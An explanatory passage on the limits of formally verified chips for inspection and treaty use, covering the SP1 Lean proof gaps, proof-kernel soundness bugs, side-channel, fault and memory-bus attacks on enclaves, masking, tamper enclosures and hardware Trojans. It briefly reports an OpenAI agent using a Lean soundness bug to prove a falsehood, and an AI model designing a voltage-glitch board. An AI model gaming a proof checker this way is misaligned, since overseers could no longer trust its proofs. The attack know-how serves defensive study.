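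By then companies had money at stake. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* report that Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in a railway signalling system, was threatening to sue over alleged misrepresentation. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes a later lawsuit by Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry. The technology sold poorly, partly because the processor was slow and customers preferred established ones. Charter took the ministry to the High Court in January 1991, and one of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by claiming a proof of its design.

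The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof. In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" but that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard, 1991). He added that the ministry didn't use VIPER in any of its own safety-critical systems.

MacKenzie notes that the original claim could be defended on the grounds that mathematicians rarely write out every logical step, so it may be unfair to demand this of engineers. That might excuse RSRE's informal translations between design languages, but it is a weaker excuse for the simulations, because their coverage depended on how carefully engineers had chosen the patterns.

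### The bug in SP1 Hypercube

VIPER's advertisers claimed a formal proof that nobody had finished. In the more recent case of Succinct's SP1 Hypercube, the proofs were mostly real. SP1 Hypercube is software that runs a RISC-V program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which others can check instead of rerunning the program.

The parts of SP1, which Succinct calls "chips", are arithmetic circuits rather than silicon. Each is a set of equations that must hold for every row of a table of numbers. A row records the execution of one instruction, and the equations should hold only if the recorded result is right.

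In Succinct's October 2025 announcement, *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube*, the company and Nethermind said they had partnered to verify all the core chips in Lean. They claimed to have covered 62 instructions. For each instruction, a Lean theorem should show that any row satisfying the equations agrees with the official RISC-V specification. These theorems are separate from the cryptographic proofs, which concern individual runs of a program.

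Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared the claim with the published Lean code.

| State of the theorem | Instructions |
|---|---:|
| Complete and correct | 51 |
| Valid, but excludes some legal inputs | 1 |
| Assumptions contradict each other | 1 |
| Proof unfinished | 6 |
| No theorem | 3 |

The bug was in JALR, an instruction that jumps to a calculated address. JALR adds a constant to a register and then sets the last bit of the sum to 0. SP1 left out the second step. If the register holds 1,000 and the constant is 1, a correct processor jumps to 1,000. SP1 calculated 1,001 and failed because 1,001 is not divisible by four.

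The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was divisible by four. The proof was valid, but the theorem didn't apply to a sum of 1,001. According to a comment beside the assumption, the assumption could be proved from a newer version of SP1. A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the error. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, and the other failure came from an instruction that SP1 had never implemented.

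The bug stopped SP1 from producing a proof for some legal programs, which an attacker might use to disrupt a service, but it didn't let anyone pass off a false result as true. The Lean project didn't try to rule out such bugs, because it aimed to show only that accepted rows are correct, not that SP1 can produce an acceptable row for every correct execution. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

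Alex Hicks then used an AI agent to list and assess every theorem. In the theorem for the SLTI instruction, a copying error had produced two assumptions that required the same table entry to be both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy both, so the theorem was vacuously true. The equations for SLTI were correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the error was fixed. Four of the six unfinished theorems had the wrong specification. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes with one that loads a single byte, so finishing the proofs wouldn't have helped.

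Even the 51 complete theorems cover only one instruction at a time. Proving that a whole program ran correctly also requires showing that the rows fit together and that memory returns what the program stored there. Succinct's announcement listed these as unproved assumptions. Another project, *SP1 Lean*, aims to connect the equations that SP1 actually enforces to the official RISC-V model.

Specifications can often be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit that found flaws in 81 of 161 tasks for generating verified code in Lean. One possible safeguard is to write the specification again and prove that the two versions are equivalent. In seven runs of the audit, however, an AI model's specification passed this check against a flawed original. Three of the new specifications repeated the original's mistake, and two reused a faulty definition from it. The other two equivalence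 proofs were vacuous because, for some inputs, no program could satisfy either specification.

### Errors in translation

Most of VIPER's problems arose where one formalism met another, according to the summary *VIPER project*. Translation programs avoid some human mistakes but can introduce their own. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests four sets of tools that turn programs into arithmetic circuits. The researchers supplied false records of a program's execution to see whether the tools would accept them. They found 13 bugs, seven of which could let a dishonest party prove a result that doesn't follow from the program. One tool left out equations after return statements. A proof about the original program would still be valid but wouldn't apply to the circuit.

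Hardware projects face the same risk from unproved translators, such as Granite's, and from synthesis tools, which change a design much more. Kershaw recommended repeating the work with different tools, so that an error would have to occur in both to go unnoticed. RSRE therefore sponsored a second, independent gate-level design of VIPER.

### Checking a rival's proof

In a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel does the final checking. If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how they found it or whether they were honest. One state could therefore check another's proof on its own computers, using a kernel that its experts had examined or written.

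Cohn described a similar plan, which she credited to K. Hanna. Researchers would agree on a standard proof format so that a computer at one site could check a proof produced at another. She noted that checking a proof is generally much easier than constructing one.

When a model checker or solver reports only that it has found a proof, the recipient has to trust a large program. Some automatic tools also produce a certificate, a record that a proof assistant can use to build a proof, which its kernel then checks. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in mathematics, used certificates this way in Lean.

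The kernel can also have a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Any other statement then follows in ordinary logic. *The Equational Theories Project* calls such bugs rare but not unknown. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a paper about proofs of AI safety, Lean's developers fixed four soundness problems in two releases in 2026, all found with the help of AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a falsehood in two ways.

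An honest author is unlikely to depend on a soundness bug by accident, but a dishonest one could search for a bug and use it to "prove" that a leaky chip is secure. The recipient can make this harder by checking the proof with two independently written kernels and rechecking it whenever either kernel is fixed. Lean also lets users add statements to its working environment without checking them, so the recipient should run the whole proof through the kernel rather than accept a file the supplier has already processed.

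Gunton points out another risk. Lean's elaborator translates the statements people write into the kernel's more detailed language. An error in the elaborator might lead the kernel to check a different statement from the one people thought they had written, though it can't make the kernel accept a falsehood.

### Designs that come with a proof

Chip makers often buy parts of a design from other companies, and a supplier could hide a hardware Trojan in those parts. In 2012 Eric Love, Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris proposed proof-carrying hardware as a defence. They adapted the idea from proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

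The buyer and supplier first agree on the security properties the circuit must have and write them in formal logic. These properties limit what the circuit may do but need not specify everything it does. The supplier then delivers the Verilog code with a proof in Coq (now Rocq) that the code has the agreed properties. The buyer runs the proof checker, which takes far less work than writing the proof. Love, Jin and Makris demonstrated the method on simple circuits.

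The buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier's proof but does have to understand the theorem. Suppose the supplier delivers a PIN comparator whose answer wire is 1 for "yes" and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that the answer wire behaves identically for any two secrets that both differ from the guess. This is true of both the repaired comparator and the leaky one, because the answer wire stays at 0 after a wrong guess in either circuit. The leak is in the timing of the "done" wire, which the theorem doesn't cover. A buyer who overlooked this would accept the leaky circuit, because its proof would pass the proof checker.

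The buyer can test the theorem by adding a known leak to the design and checking whether the theorem still holds. If it does, as here, the theorem is too weak. To detect contradictory assumptions like those for SLTI, the buyer can ask for an example that satisfies them all. The buyer should also generate the Coq description from the delivered Verilog, since the supplier might otherwise have proved something about a different circuit. None of these checks would detect flaws added during manufacture.

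### What to ask about a "formally verified" chip

1. Is it a physical chip? The name may refer to a simulated prototype, a design or, as with SP1, a set of equations.
2. Which descriptions does the proof connect? "Verified at RTL" is a meaningful claim, but "verified" alone is not. If there are several levels, ask whether a finished proof covers every link between them.
3. What property does the theorem state? A proof that a processor gives correct results may say nothing about secrecy or integrity.
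4. What can the observer see, and what may the design reveal? For a secrecy proof, check that the observations include timing and read the list of permitted releases.
5. What does the proof assume about inputs, software, memory and resets? Ask for a realistic example that satisfies every assumption at once, and for a list of legal situations that the assumptions exclude.
6. How much of the design does it cover? Compare the theorems with the full list of instructions, operating modes and components, and check whether anyone has proved that the parts work together.
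7. Is the proof finished? Ask for an automatically generated list of axioms and missing steps. If the result comes from a model checker, ask whether it holds for any number of clock cycles.
8. Which versions did the researchers verify? An outsider should be able to rebuild the proof from named versions of the design, the specification and the tools. Gunton found that the SP1 proofs didn't identify the version of SP1 they were about.
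9. Which tools must be correct? Include the proof checker, any solver, and every program that translates the design before or after the proof.
10. Who else has checked it? Someone independent should rerun the proof, read the theorem and its definitions, and put the design through ordinary tests.

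## Why do physical attacks escape the proofs?

A design can pass all ten of these questions and still leak secrets to someone with the right measuring equipment. The proofs describe a chip as 0s and 1s, but the chip works with voltages, which anyone with access to it may be able to measure or disturb.

### Voltages treated as bits

A wire in a chip can carry any voltage between zero and the supply voltage. The gate at its end treats a low voltage as 0 and a high one as 1. When a gate's inputs change, its output needs a short time to settle and may switch back and forth first. Registers don't record this switching because they store a new value only at the clock tick. If the clock is slow enough for every signal to settle, and the supply voltage and temperature stay within their limits, the chip goes through the same states as its netlist. The netlist leaves out voltages and settling times,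 a simplification engineers call the digital abstraction.

The proofs assume that every wire holds 0 or 1 at each clock tick, that registers change only as the design specifies, and that an attacker sees only the outputs in O. Each class of physical attack breaks at least one of these assumptions, as the repaired PIN comparator illustrates.

The comparator always takes four cycles, and an internal flag goes up at the first digit that doesn't match. A wire that changes draws more current than one that doesn't. An attacker who measures the supply current precisely enough could see in which cycle the flag goes up and find the PIN digit by digit, as with the original circuit. The secrecy theorem is still true, but its O contains only the two output wires, not the supply current. Electromagnetic radiation can reveal the same information, because it comes from the same currents.

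A fault attack changes what the circuit does. A sudden drop in the supply voltage can delay a signal enough that a register stores the wrong value, and a laser pulse can flip a bit directly. If either fault keeps the flag from being set, the comparator accepts a wrong guess. The chip has then taken a step that the model doesn't include, so no theorem about the model applies.

An attacker can use a probe to read an internal wire, such as one that carries the stored PIN. Like a power measurement, this makes O too small, but the probe gives the attacker exact bits. If the device keeps the PIN in a separate memory chip, an attacker can also read the PIN on its way to the processor or substitute a different value. Substituting a value breaks an assumption about the circuit's surroundings, that memory returns what the circuit last stored there.

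### Three attacks on commercial chips

Attackers can sometimes measure power without physical access. AMD describes PowerHooK, a software attack on its confidential virtual machines that uses small differences in power consumption to extract secrets such as bytes of an AES key. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities and notes that it depends on access to RAPL, the interface that lets software read the processor's power use.

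Nvidia used the same die in its A100 AI accelerator and in a cheaper cryptocurrency-mining card, where firmware and fuses (settings burned into the chip) disable most of the memory. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher known as Kate recently disturbed the power supply to the mining card's die and wrote fuses that Nvidia had designed to be unwritable. The 8-gigabyte card then had 80 gigabytes available, and more processing units than a retail A100. The account comes from Kate alone, and she left several of the card's features untested or incomplete. She also said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for the attack, so the skill needed for such attacks may be falling too.

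Optical probing works through the back of a chip because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD published two bulletins in 2026 about researchers who probed its older reprogrammable chips this way. One group reconstructed complete netlists, and another researcher recovered part of a chip's encrypted configuration in readable form. AMD considered both attacks outside the chips' threat model, the list of attacks they are meant to resist.

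### Reading and changing memory traffic

A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor, so the machine's owner can reach the wires that connect them to it. In 2025 two research groups used these wires to break the main commercial enclave products: Intel's SGX, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The last two protect whole virtual machines, as Arm's realms do. Both research groups placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. Another attack followed in September 2026.

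| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | Secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel, signing keys on AMD |
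| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $200 | Control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations on TDX; less on AMD |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The price of Battering RAM's interposer was reported by KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap between $50 and $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that equipment of this kind would cost about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who built theirs from second-hand parts, call that figure vastly overestimated in *TEE.fail*.

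All these products encrypt the data they send to memory. WireTap and TEE.fail succeeded because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can therefore see when a value recurs at an address without decrypting it. If a memory location only holds "yes" or "no", its traffic contains just two ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper who learns what one of them stands for also knows the other.

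Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys on AMD's processors from a constant-time program in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Constant-time programming gave no protection because they saw the encrypted stored data as well as the timing. They also extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a false attestation for any program, including one that ran without protection. Finally, they presented an attestation from an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer as their own.

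One could add the memory traffic to O and try to prove secrecy. With deterministic encryption, the proof should fail because the pattern of repeated ciphertexts depends on the secret. Adding fresh randomness to every write would remove the pattern, but two runs would then produce different ciphertexts, so requiring O(p, s) = O(p, s′) would be too strict. The proof would instead need a cryptographic argument that no feasible computation can tell the two runs apart.

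Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with memory traffic. Battering RAM makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory. DDRop makes some of the processor's writes disappear, so that the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain in *DDRop* that the encryption cannot detect that it is out of date. They report that their board runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attacker also needs prior control of the server's software.

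Proofs about enclave monitors model memory as a table that always returns the last value written, but a physical attack can keep writes from reaching memory. A monitor might correctly erase a page before giving it to another enclave, but if the attack blocks the erasing writes, the new owner can read the old contents.

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It doesn't plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An optional integrity check on its newer server processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats that later attack as out of scope. AMD does the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus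 Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and both companies gave it for DDRop.

The version of SGX for personal computers had better encryption, which varied on every write and so defeated this class of attack. Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). That design supported 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, whereas the server version was meant to reach a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

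Some services now accept an attestation only if they can confirm that the processor is in a trusted data centre. This can work for a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards, but it wouldn't reassure an inspector, because the host owns the building and employs the guards.

### Hiding a bit from one probe

Memory encryption doesn't help inside the processor, which has to work on the secret itself. Circuits can instead use masking, which splits the secret into parts that each look random. To store a secret bit x, the circuit draws a random bit r and keeps two shares, r and x ⊕ r. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then so is x ⊕ r, whatever x is. An attacker who reads only one share learns nothing about x, but reading both reveals it, since r ⊕ (x ⊕ r) = x.

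In *Private Circuits* (2003), Ishai, Sahai and Wagner turned this idea into a definition, the probing model. The attacker chooses any d wires and reads their values. The circuit is secure if, for every choice of d wires, those values have the same probability distribution whatever the secret is. This is noninterference with distributions in place of single values. Protection against d probes requires at least d + 1 shares.

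A power measurement combines the activity of thousands of wires with a lot of noise, so it isn't much like a probe. But Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014), in *Unifying Leakage Models*, proved that a circuit that resists enough probes also resists sufficiently noisy measurements of all its wires. Whether measurements of a particular chip are that noisy has to be tested in a laboratory.

The probing model still relies on the digital abstraction, in which wires hold settled values, and this again causes problems. Suppose a circuit replaces the mask r with a new random bit s. One gate computes (x ⊕ r) ⊕ s, and a second gate combines the result with r, which leaves x ⊕ s. Each wire is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 whatever x is, so a proof of security against one probe succeeds.

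But suppose s arrives slightly late and its wire still holds 0. The first gate then outputs x ⊕ r, the second gate combines this with r, and for a moment the output wire carries x itself. This glitch ends before the clock tick and doesn't affect the result, but it draws current that depends on x. The proof doesn't cover this leak because its model contained no gate delays.

Designers can prevent the leak by placing a register after the first gate, so that the second gate receives only the settled value one cycle later. Verification tools check the repair by assuming a stronger probe that reads every input and register that can influence the chosen wire during the current cycle. In the original circuit, a probe on the output reads x ⊕ r, s and r, and combining x ⊕ r with r reveals x. In the repaired circuit, it reads (x ⊕ r) ⊕ s and r, which reveal nothing about x as long as s is random and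 unknown.

A synthesis tool can also undo masking by reordering operations. If the circuit combines x ⊕ r with r before adding s, the result is the same, but a wire carries x for the whole cycle. A tool that preserves only logical equivalence may produce either order, so engineers need to check the netlist as well as the RTL.

### Masked programs on Ibex

Masked software can also leak because the programmer doesn't control how the processor moves the shares. If a register holds r and the next instruction overwrites it with x ⊕ r, the stored bit flips exactly when x is 1. The register's power consumption depends on whether the bit flips, so it reveals x even though the program never combines the shares.

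*Coco* (Gigerl, Hadzic and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for this problem. The user supplies a processor's netlist and a masked program, and marks which registers and memory locations hold shares of which secret. The tool follows the program cycle by cycle and uses a logic solver to check whether any wire could depend on a secret, including through glitches.

Masked programs leaked on the original Ibex. For example, glitches in the selectors that read the registers could combine shares from registers that the current instruction wasn't using. The researchers fixed the leaks, mostly in hardware, which made the processor about 10% larger and barely affected its speed. Coco then verified a masked version of one small step of the Keccak hash function in about 156 seconds. Measurements on a reprogrammable chip supported the result.

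Each Coco proof covers one program on one netlist, so checking a large program takes a lot of computation. *Power Contracts* (Bloem, Gigerl and colleagues, 2022) separates the hardware proof from the software check. A power contract resembles a leakage contract but specifies which values an instruction may leak together, such as the old and new contents of a register. The paper proves that Ibex's netlist leaks no more than its contract allows. Programmers can then check their masked code against the contract alone, and a manufacturer could publish a contract without revealing the processor's design.

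Both methods depend on a model of what consumes power. A netlist doesn't show where the wires lie on the chip, so the proofs leave out coupling, in which a signal change on one wire disturbs neighbouring wires. The proofs also cover only a small in-order processor. Lau and colleagues left power out of Granite's proof, so no single theorem yet covers a processor's correctness, timing and power together.

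### Proofs that allow for faults

Formal methods can deal with faults if a fault model is specified first. The model states what a fault does (flips a bit, for instance), where and when it can happen, and the maximum number of faults, k, in one run. With k faults or fewer, the circuit must either behave correctly or raise an alarm.

The comparator could keep its mismatch flag in two registers and raise an alarm if they differ. Then a single flipped bit can't make it accept a wrong guess undetected, provided the alarm and the output logic have similar protection. An attacker who flips the flag in both registers would still succeed.

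Trying every fault soon becomes impossible. A circuit with 20,000 gates that runs for 1,000 cycles has 20 million possible single bit flips and about 200 trillion possible pairs. *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dividing a processor into parts and proving by induction that faults can't spread between them undetected.

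They applied the method to OpenTitan, where two copies of Ibex run the same instructions and the hardware compares their outputs. They proved that this arrangement withstands any single bit flip. They also found a weakness in the register file, fixed it, verified the fix and had it included in OpenTitan. Because they had proved the processor's protection, they could analyse OpenTitan's secure boot, which checks at start-up that only authorised software runs. This analysis had previously been too large to carry out.

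A disturbance like the one on Nvidia's die can affect many gates at once, and a laser may flip several neighbouring bits, so a theorem about one bit flip doesn't cover either case. Choosing k, the number of faults the proof allows for, requires a judgement about the attacker's equipment that can't be checked by the proof itself.

### Enclosures

A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around a chip or a group of chips, unlike an enclave, which isolates software. It is meant to keep probes and interposers away from the wires, so that the proofs' assumptions about the attacker might hold. *Part II* of a series on the guarantee-processor proposal (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares enclosure options for AI accelerators. These options are still proposals, although similar enclosures have protected cryptographic devices for decades.

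A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. Data centres could use seals and cameras like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and they usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection.

A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts during the attack. One design embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls and continuously measures its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages or temperatures, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. Erasing the keys and data protects secrets, but to stop the host from using an accelerator outside the agreed rules, the enclosure has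 to disable the accelerator permanently, for example with a burst of excess voltage.

A physically unclonable function can also derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the mesh, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without active sensors.

AI accelerators are harder to enclose than a small cryptographic module. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get out through the barrier. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside. An enclosure that people can open for repairs is also less secure. A large sealed enclosure could contain spare accelerators instead, but an attacker who defeated it would gain access to all of them.

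AMD plans to build some of this protection into the chip's package. Its Versal TR devices have a second die bonded to the back of the main one, which senses physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes it. TechRadar reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and that AMD says tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof.

The best-known certification for such protection is FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices with four levels. For physical security, level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, such as a broken seal. At level 3, the device must also erase its secret keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires it to detect penetration from any direction and to cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, sold by IBM and Private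 Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

A certificate means only that the device resisted a laboratory's tests. Manufacturers publish little about how their protection works, which may slow attackers down but also keeps inspectors from examining the design.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the same series, consider physical defences much less suitable for formal verification than the chip's logic or firmware. They call hardware security a less established science than cryptography and think a deliberate weakness in a physical defence might be even harder to spot than one in an encryption standard. Physical defences are harder to verify partly because nobody has a complete list of the tools that might get through a barrier, whereas a netlist has a fixed list of gates and a rule for each. Engineers could prove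 that the control logic erases the key within a certain number of cycles after a mesh reading leaves its permitted range, but they would still need experiments to show that every intrusion changes the reading.

Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters most when an attacker needs many devices. Stealing a model might take only one compromised accelerator, but breaking a limit on AI training would take a large number, and each one adds to the expense and the risk of discovery.

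## How could an inspector know that the chip is the one that was proved?

An enclosure can keep people from changing a chip after it leaves the factory, but it doesn't help if the factory made the wrong chip. The inspector needs evidence for every step from the proved RTL to the silicon, and so does the host, because an altered chip could send the host's secrets to whoever altered it. Engineers can check the early steps by computer, since the RTL, netlist and layout are all files. For the later steps, someone has to examine the chips or watch the factory make them.

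### From RTL to layout

GLIFT and Coco work on the netlist, but most of the newer proofs are about RTL. For an RTL proof, the inspector also has to know that the synthesis tool preserved the design's behaviour. The usual method is equivalence checking, in which a program proves that the RTL and the netlist compute the same thing.

Suppose the PIN comparator works on one bit at a time. Its mismatch flag f should go up when the guessed bit g differs from the secret bit d, and then stay up. In the RTL, the flag's next value is f + (g ⊕ d). A synthesis tool might build this from different gates, as

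not ((not f) · (not (g ⊕ d))).

The equivalence checker pairs the flag in the RTL with the flag in the netlist, then uses a logic solver to look for values of f, g and d that make the two formulas differ. No such values exist here. If the synthesis tool had left out the outer "not", the solver could return f = g = d = 0 as a counterexample, because the RTL would give 0 and the netlist 1.

If the checker matches every register and output, and shows that the RTL and the netlist start in the same state, their outputs agree in every clock cycle. O(p, s) is then the same function for both, so a secrecy theorem about the RTL also holds for the netlist. Theorems about masking are an exception, because synthesis can undo masking without changing any output.

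The check becomes harder if the tool has moved logic from one side of a register to the other, because the registers no longer match one to one. Engineers also commonly add test circuitry that links the registers into a chain so factory equipment can read them. They normally check equivalence with this test mode switched off. An inspector or host who relies on the result must make sure nobody can switch it on later.

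Verified synthesis would remove the need to check each design, because the tool itself would come with a proof that its netlists always behave like the RTL. The CompCert compiler has a similar proof for C programs. Engineers have to repeat equivalence checking for every version of the design, but they can use any synthesis tool. The inspector could also run an independently written equivalence checker instead of trusting the host's tools.

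The next link is a layout-versus-schematic check. Software works out the transistors and connections from the shapes in the layout and compares them with the netlist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), mentions another option, which is to rerun the design tools from the HDL and see whether they produce the same layout. But the tools may give a different result each time, and running them on a modern commercial design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A guarantee processor would be much smaller than most such designs.

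### Changes that leave the design files alone

Most chip design companies send their layouts to another company's factory. Someone could alter the file on the way, or a factory employee could change the masks, the stencils that define each layer of the chip. A hardware Trojan inserted at this stage leaves the RTL, the netlist and the designer's copy of the layout untouched, so every proof about them remains valid. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out in *A2* that designers rely on tests of the finished chips to catch such changes, and that an attacker can choose a trigger those tests are unlikely to set off.

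In 2013 Becker and colleagues demonstrated a Trojan that adds no circuitry. A factory makes transistors by adding small amounts of elements called dopants to regions of the silicon. The choice of dopant determines whether a region conducts with negative or positive charges. By reversing it in selected transistors, an attacker can, for example, fix a gate's output at 0 or 1. The wiring doesn't change, so the chip looks normal in ordinary optical inspection, even when compared with a chip known to be good. In *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier notes that an attacker could do this as late as when the masks are made.

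One of the two designs that Becker and colleagues altered was based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, the Trojan could reduce the security of the generator's numbers from 128 bits to any level the attacker chose. At 32 bits, an attacker has to try only about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can do. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute.

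If a treaty chip made its signing key with such a generator, the attacker could find the key and forge reports. The proof about the chip's RTL would not prevent this, because it would treat random numbers as an input that nobody can predict.

Yang and colleagues built the trigger for their A2 Trojan from a capacitor and a few transistors. It is about the size of a single gate and fits into the empty space found on most chips, whereas a conventional trigger might count rare events with a digital counter made of hundreds of gates. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. A program that switches it many times in quick succession fills the capacitor, and the Trojan then forces a register to a new value. The researchers had an open-source processor manufactured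 with this Trojan, and the attacker's program gained full privileges on it.

No search of the RTL or the netlist could find A2, because a digital model doesn't represent the capacitor or its stored charge. Functional tests would find it only if they happened to include the sequence that triggers it.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Engineers can look for changes like these by taking a chip apart, which destroys it. They remove material with chemicals and abrasives until they reach the layer they want, then photograph it with a scanning electron microscope.

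Endres Puschner and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on chips from four generations of manufacturing, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They couldn't add Trojans to existing chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, made small changes to his design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The other researchers then looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what had changed or where.

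They ground the chips down from the back and took several thousand images of the lowest layers. These layers contain the standard cells, which are ready-made gates and other small circuits that designers choose from a library. Software aligned the images with the layout and compared the cells one by one. The work was delicate because a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

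The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

The results left open whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images to find out. They focused on vias, the vertical connections between layers, which show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. Their software flags a cell if its dots match another type better than the type the layout specifies.

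In 24 of the 40 changes, Moos had replaced one standard cell with another. The two methods performed as follows on those 24.

| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

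The new method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it wrongly identified bright blemishes as vias. The older method, which compares whole images, worked better on that chip, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

### Cells that look alike

Finding all 24 replacements doesn't show that a real attack would be caught, because the 2023 study chose them at random, and a real attacker would pick cells that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by the proportion of vias that line up, so a score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

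Five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, as did one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The closest pair in the 65-nanometre library scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes are a gate and its opposite, such as exclusive-OR and its inverse, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. A clearer image of the same layers wouldn't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues found no identical patterns in a 55-nanometre library, but many similar ones.

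The researchers used these pairs to design a Trojan for Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan. They laid out the whole core in the 65- and 28-nanometre technologies, then swapped three cells in one version and two in the other, leaving the wiring unchanged. The check on whether a program has enough privilege now always passes, so any program can read protected memory. The earlier proofs about Ibex would still be true of its RTL.

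Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture the altered Ibex. They used existing images of the same cells to infer that the swaps would be invisible. The Trojan is always on, so a test that tries a forbidden access would expose it. A version that waits for a trigger would need more swaps, which would give the inspector more to find.

Designers can prevent this particular attack with little extra area or power. For the 28-nanometre Ibex, the researchers set the design tools to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The chip grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but the design would no longer contain a cell that looks like it.

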